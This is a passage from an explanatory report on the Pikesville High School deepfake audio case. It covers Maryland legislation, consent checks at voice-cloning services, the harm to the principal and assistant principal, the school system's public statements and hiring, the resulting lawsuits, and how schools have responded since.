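Legislators followed some of this advice by removing "mislead" and limiting the felony to defined kinds of harm, but they added no exemptions and still let judges block a deepfake in advance. An obvious joke should be safe because its maker does not intend to deceive anyone. But the public defender's worry seems reasonable for deadpan satire that fools some viewers and badly distresses its target.

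### No duty on cloning services

Senate Bill 8 places no requirements on companies that sell voice cloning, such as checking for consent, keeping records or labeling their output. A company that only fails to check for consent would rarely have fraudulent intent. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted the bill to also state that online services are not liable for what their users post, but legislators did not include that provision.

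Voice-cloning companies can therefore largely decide for themselves whether to check for consent. Consumer Reports tested six services for its March 2025 report. At ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, its tester only had to tick a box or similarly state that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Resemble AI asked for a live recording, but the testers got around this by playing existing audio from a computer, NBC Miami reported.

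Descript had the best check. Users had to record a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without a clone of the voice from another service. But four other services required little more than ticking a box, so getting such a clone was not hard. The companies may have changed their checks since.

A tick-box would not have stopped anyone with a secret recording of Eiswert. Resemble AI's check might not have either, since the recording could be played from a computer. Descript's check would at least have required a second service. Consumer Reports argued that companies with minimal safeguards may already be breaking consumer protection laws. It asked for stronger enforcement of those laws and a technical check that the speaker has agreed.

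## What did the recording do to Eiswert and the school?

Baltimore County Public Schools removed Eiswert from Pikesville High School as soon as the clip spread, and he never returned to his job there. Police publicly cleared him on April 25, 2024, 99 days after the Instagram post. In the meantime, strangers threatened him and his family, and many people in Pikesville believed he was racist.

### Eiswert's life after the clip

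In one message, someone told Eiswert that everyone would be better off with him "on the other side of dirt", Segelbaum and Griffin reported from the plea hearing. The BBC's reporter found dozens of abusive posts about him on social media. Burke, the head of Eiswert's union, said the principal's family was also getting harassing calls and emails, and that BCPS had helped arrange the police presence at the house (Price, 2024).

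BCPS put Eiswert on paid leave. His lawyers later wrote that he was "locked out of his email" and "cut off from colleagues", according to WMAR's *Former Pikesville principal sues Baltimore County school system*. Employers often do this during an investigation, but losing access to his email and colleagues made it harder for him to tell his staff that the recording was fake.

Eiswert did not get his old job back after police cleared him. In June 2024 he became principal of Sparrows Point Middle School, also in Baltimore County, according to Law Commentary's *Former Baltimore Principal Sues Over AI Audio Clip*. His lawyers said that he had no say in the move and that it violated his contract. It is arguable whether the move was a demotion, since he kept the title of principal but went from a high school to a middle school. In *Deepfakes Expose Public School Employees to New Threats* (Banerji,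 2024), Adam Blaylock, a lawyer who works with school districts in Michigan, said that a principal in this position would struggle to show damages without a firing or a demotion.

Eiswert spoke in court on the day of Darien's plea, 15 months after the clip came out. He said he had gone overnight from a respected educator with 27 years in the county to a "racist and antisemite who said vile things about students and teachers". He said he was slowly rebuilding his career and beginning to heal, but "this experience will never leave me".

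### Inside the school

Angry and worried callers overwhelmed the front desk at Pikesville High. Staff said they felt unsafe, and police increased their presence at the school. Some teachers feared that Darien had hidden recording devices elsewhere in the building.

That fear was reasonable, because anyone who believed the clip also believed that somebody had secretly recorded the principal in private. The fear was still reasonable after the clip was proved fake, because prosecutors later said Darien had made it from audio of a real private conversation in Eiswert's office.

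Baltimore County Public Schools sent in extra counselors and held "healing circles" for students and staff, according to its *January 30, 2024, Staff and Community Update* (2024). It also put two administrators in charge of the building, who stayed until the end of the school year.

### Anger that outlasted the correction

In August 2024, four months after the arrest, the BBC's reporter met a woman named Sharon outside a house opposite the school. Sharon talked for several minutes as though the clip were real, and said it made her more fearful because other people join in when someone says such things. When her husband called from the car that it was fake, she agreed that she had found that out later but said she was still angry.

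A friend of Malone, the podcaster who had shared the clip, had never heard that it was fake. Malone thought many people in Baltimore still didn't know.

These are only a few conversations, and a reporter looking for lasting damage will naturally use the most striking ones. Nobody seems to have surveyed the town, so we don't know how many residents still believe the clip. More publicity could reach people like Malone's friend, but it would do little for Sharon, who already knew the facts. The reporter found that the clip stayed with people who had believed it even briefly, especially if it matched racism they had experienced themselves. Even if the recording wasn't real, they thought it reflected what such people believed.

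### What BCPS told the public

Myriam Rogers led BCPS throughout the case. On the day the clip spread, her *January 17, 2024, Community Update* (Rogers, 2024) told staff and families that BCPS "cannot confirm the veracity of this recording at this time" and described it as "allegedly" of the principal. Rogers condemned the statements in the recording and promised that BCPS would not tolerate disparaging remarks about anyone in its community.

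Eiswert's lawyers argued that Rogers implied the words were genuine by condemning them, and they dismissed her caveat as a "tepid qualification". This criticism seems a little harsh for the first day. BCPS had just received the clip, her caveat was accurate, and Black and Jewish families would have expected the superintendent to say something about the words, whoever had produced them.

Eiswert has a much stronger complaint about the following weeks. According to the lawsuit he later filed, his union gave BCPS an expert analysis within 48 hours. The experts concluded that the clip was "at a minimum, substantially altered" and "possibly entirely fabricated using AI tools", The Baltimore Banner reported. Eiswert also passed a polygraph test. Yet when reporters asked Rogers about AI on January 30, she declined to comment and said BCPS would share definitive information "one way or another" as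 soon as it had any. She repeated that the statements on the recording did not reflect the school system's values.

BCPS had reasons to be careful. The experts were working for Eiswert's union, and they said only that the recording could be AI-generated. Polygraphs are unreliable, and Maryland courts do not admit their results. Police were still investigating, and BCPS said it didn't want to compromise their work. If it had declared the clip fake and been proved wrong, many parents would have concluded that it was covering for a racist principal.

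However, BCPS could have told the public that experts hired by the union had found signs of tampering and that police were checking. That would have been true whatever the police eventually found. It would hardly have alerted the culprit, because Burke had already said publicly that the clip was AI-generated. It would also have come from Eiswert's employer, which had less reason than his union to take his side. Some people would still have refused to believe it, as they had Burke, but it might have persuaded others to wait.

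On the day of the arrest, Rogers (2024) defended how BCPS had handled the case in *April 24, 2024 Staff and Community Update*, which BCPS dated a day too early. Rogers wrote that BCPS had started an investigation immediately and had turned to police and outside experts because they had the skill to test the recording. Eiswert's lawyers alleged that BCPS never conducted its own investigation. Both accounts could be true if BCPS left most of the work to the police.

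Rogers was much less cautious about Darien than she had been about the clip. A year before his plea, she wrote that investigators had "verified" that he used AI to create it. She acknowledged that the time had been difficult for Eiswert and his family, but she did not apologize to him or say outright that he had never made the remarks.

### How Darien got the job

The Baltimore Banner found at least 29 false claims on four of Darien's job applications, including at least 16 in his application to BCPS. That application contained two resumes under different names, Dazhon Darien and Darien Spaulding. Eiswert's lawyers said that Darien also lacked the teaching certificate Maryland required, and that basic vetting would have exposed him.

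Rogers blamed loopholes in the hiring process and insisted that BCPS had followed its protocols. If so, the protocols were bad, because two names on one application should have prompted someone to call the university the applicant claimed to have attended.

It is harder to show that careless hiring makes BCPS responsible for the recording. With better vetting, Darien would never have worked at Pikesville, but a made-up degree gives an employer little reason to expect that someone will fake a colleague's voice. To win a negligence claim, Eiswert would probably have had to convince a court that BCPS should have foreseen roughly this kind of harm.

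Eiswert's complaints about Darien's behavior would have helped more. According to the lawsuit, by September 2023 Darien had spent thousands of dollars on uniforms without approval and bullied students and staff, and Eiswert raised this with his superiors for several months without an urgent response. No court tested these claims, but if they are true, BCPS had warnings about how Darien treated people while it could still remove him.

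### Eiswert's lawsuit and the settlement

Eiswert sued on January 7, 2025. Maryland generally gives people one year to sue for defamation, so he had ten days left, counting from the Instagram post. His complaint asked for more than $75,000, according to Law&Crime's *'Refused to correct the record'*. The defendants included Darien, BCPS, Rogers and the two teachers who, like Darien, had received the email. Eiswert accused the teachers of spreading the clip without checking whether it was real. BCPS declined to comment on the lawsuit.

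The case later moved to federal court, where a judge wrote in October 2025 that he understood the parties had resolved it. The court records did not give the terms. BCPS told The Baltimore Banner that it was "unable to share that information", and the newspaper filed a public records request for the agreement. The terms do not appear to have come out since, so it isn't publicly known whether BCPS paid Eiswert anything or admitted any fault. A settlement would not show how strong his claims were, because parties often settle to avoid the cost and delay of a trial.

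### Kathryn Albert's lawsuit

Kathryn Albert was the assistant principal at Pikesville, and listeners took her to be the "Kathy" addressed in the clip. On June 1, 2026, she filed her own lawsuit in Baltimore County Circuit Court against Darien, BCPS, Rogers and several current and former school employees, The Baltimore Banner reported.

In her complaint, Albert says the fake recording hurt her even though she never speaks in it. She says that people called for her resignation and threatened her online, and that parents and students accused her of racism. She says she started seeing a therapist and put up security cameras and motion-sensor lights, and that her husband slept with a baseball bat nearby. According to the complaint, she transferred to another school in June 2024 to supervise online learning and "get out of the public eye". She says the top search results for her name are still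 about the clip, and that she is afraid of having her voice recorded.

She claims defamation, negligent hiring and invasion of privacy, and wants a public apology and money. Like Eiswert, she alleges that BCPS failed to correct the record despite proof that the clip was fake. BCPS did not comment on the case.

Her defamation claim may be too late, since she sued more than two years after both the clip's spread and the arrest. Maryland allows three years for most other civil claims, so the negligence claim looks safer. It may also matter more, because Darien is serving 20 years in federal prison and is unlikely to have much money.

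Eiswert settled before any trial, and no ruling in Albert's case has been reported as of early December 2026. No court has decided whether BCPS was negligent in hiring Darien or wrong to stay quiet about doubts over the recording.

### What schools have done since

In March 2023, before the Pikesville recording, students in Carmel, New York, made a deepfake video of a middle school principal shouting racist slurs and threatening Black students, Banerji reported. After Pikesville, principals told her that policy still lagged behind the technology. One in Maryland said that her district's policy on technology misuse covered cellphones and now needed language about AI. Another had advised a colleague to stop sending voice messages to students, in case someone cloned her voice.

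Education Week (2024) surveyed more than 1,100 teachers, principals and district leaders in September 2024. Of these, 67 percent believed that a deepfake had misled their students, but only 9 percent said that one had misled them personally. The 9 percent figure is probably too low, since people who are still fooled by a deepfake can't report it. More than half were somewhat or very concerned that students would make deepfakes of classmates or educators.

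Two years later, many educators still knew little about the risk, according to a new survey reported in November in *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (Banerji, 2026). In another 2026 survey, Education Week (2026) found that 34 percent of teachers had received no guidance on AI and 48 percent only informal guidance.

Illinois required schools to treat deepfakes, including audio, as a form of cyberbullying by July 1, 2026, according to *How One State's Schools Are Updating Policies to Fight AI Deepfakes* (Banerji, 2026). One principal there added definitions of AI and deepfakes to the policy, while another left hers unchanged because she thought "cyberbullying" already covered them.

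Lawmakers and schools have mostly responded to students who make sexual images of classmates. But in a 2024 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties nonprofit, 43 percent of teachers who had heard of explicit deepfakes at their school said some showed staff, K-12 Dive reported. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 requires social media companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a verified request from the victim. It would not have covered the Pikesville clip, which contained no such images.

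Clear instructions for staff might have helped at Pikesville. An Illinois principal quoted in *Deepfakes Are Supercharging Cyberbullying. How Should Schools Respond?* (Banerji, 2026) said that an associate principal at his school takes reports of deepfakes and can act on them quickly. An expert in the same article recommended telling staff and students not to share or save the material. A rule against sharing would have given the Pikesville teacher a reason not to forward the email to a student. The advice against saving makes sense for sexual images but would be a mistake for a disputed recording, because investigators need the original file.

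These policies also contain little guidance on how to treat an employee whose voice may have been faked, or what to tell parents while experts are still checking the recording. BCPS announced no new policy on either question in its January and April 2024 updates on the case, and there is no sign in later coverage that it has adopted one.
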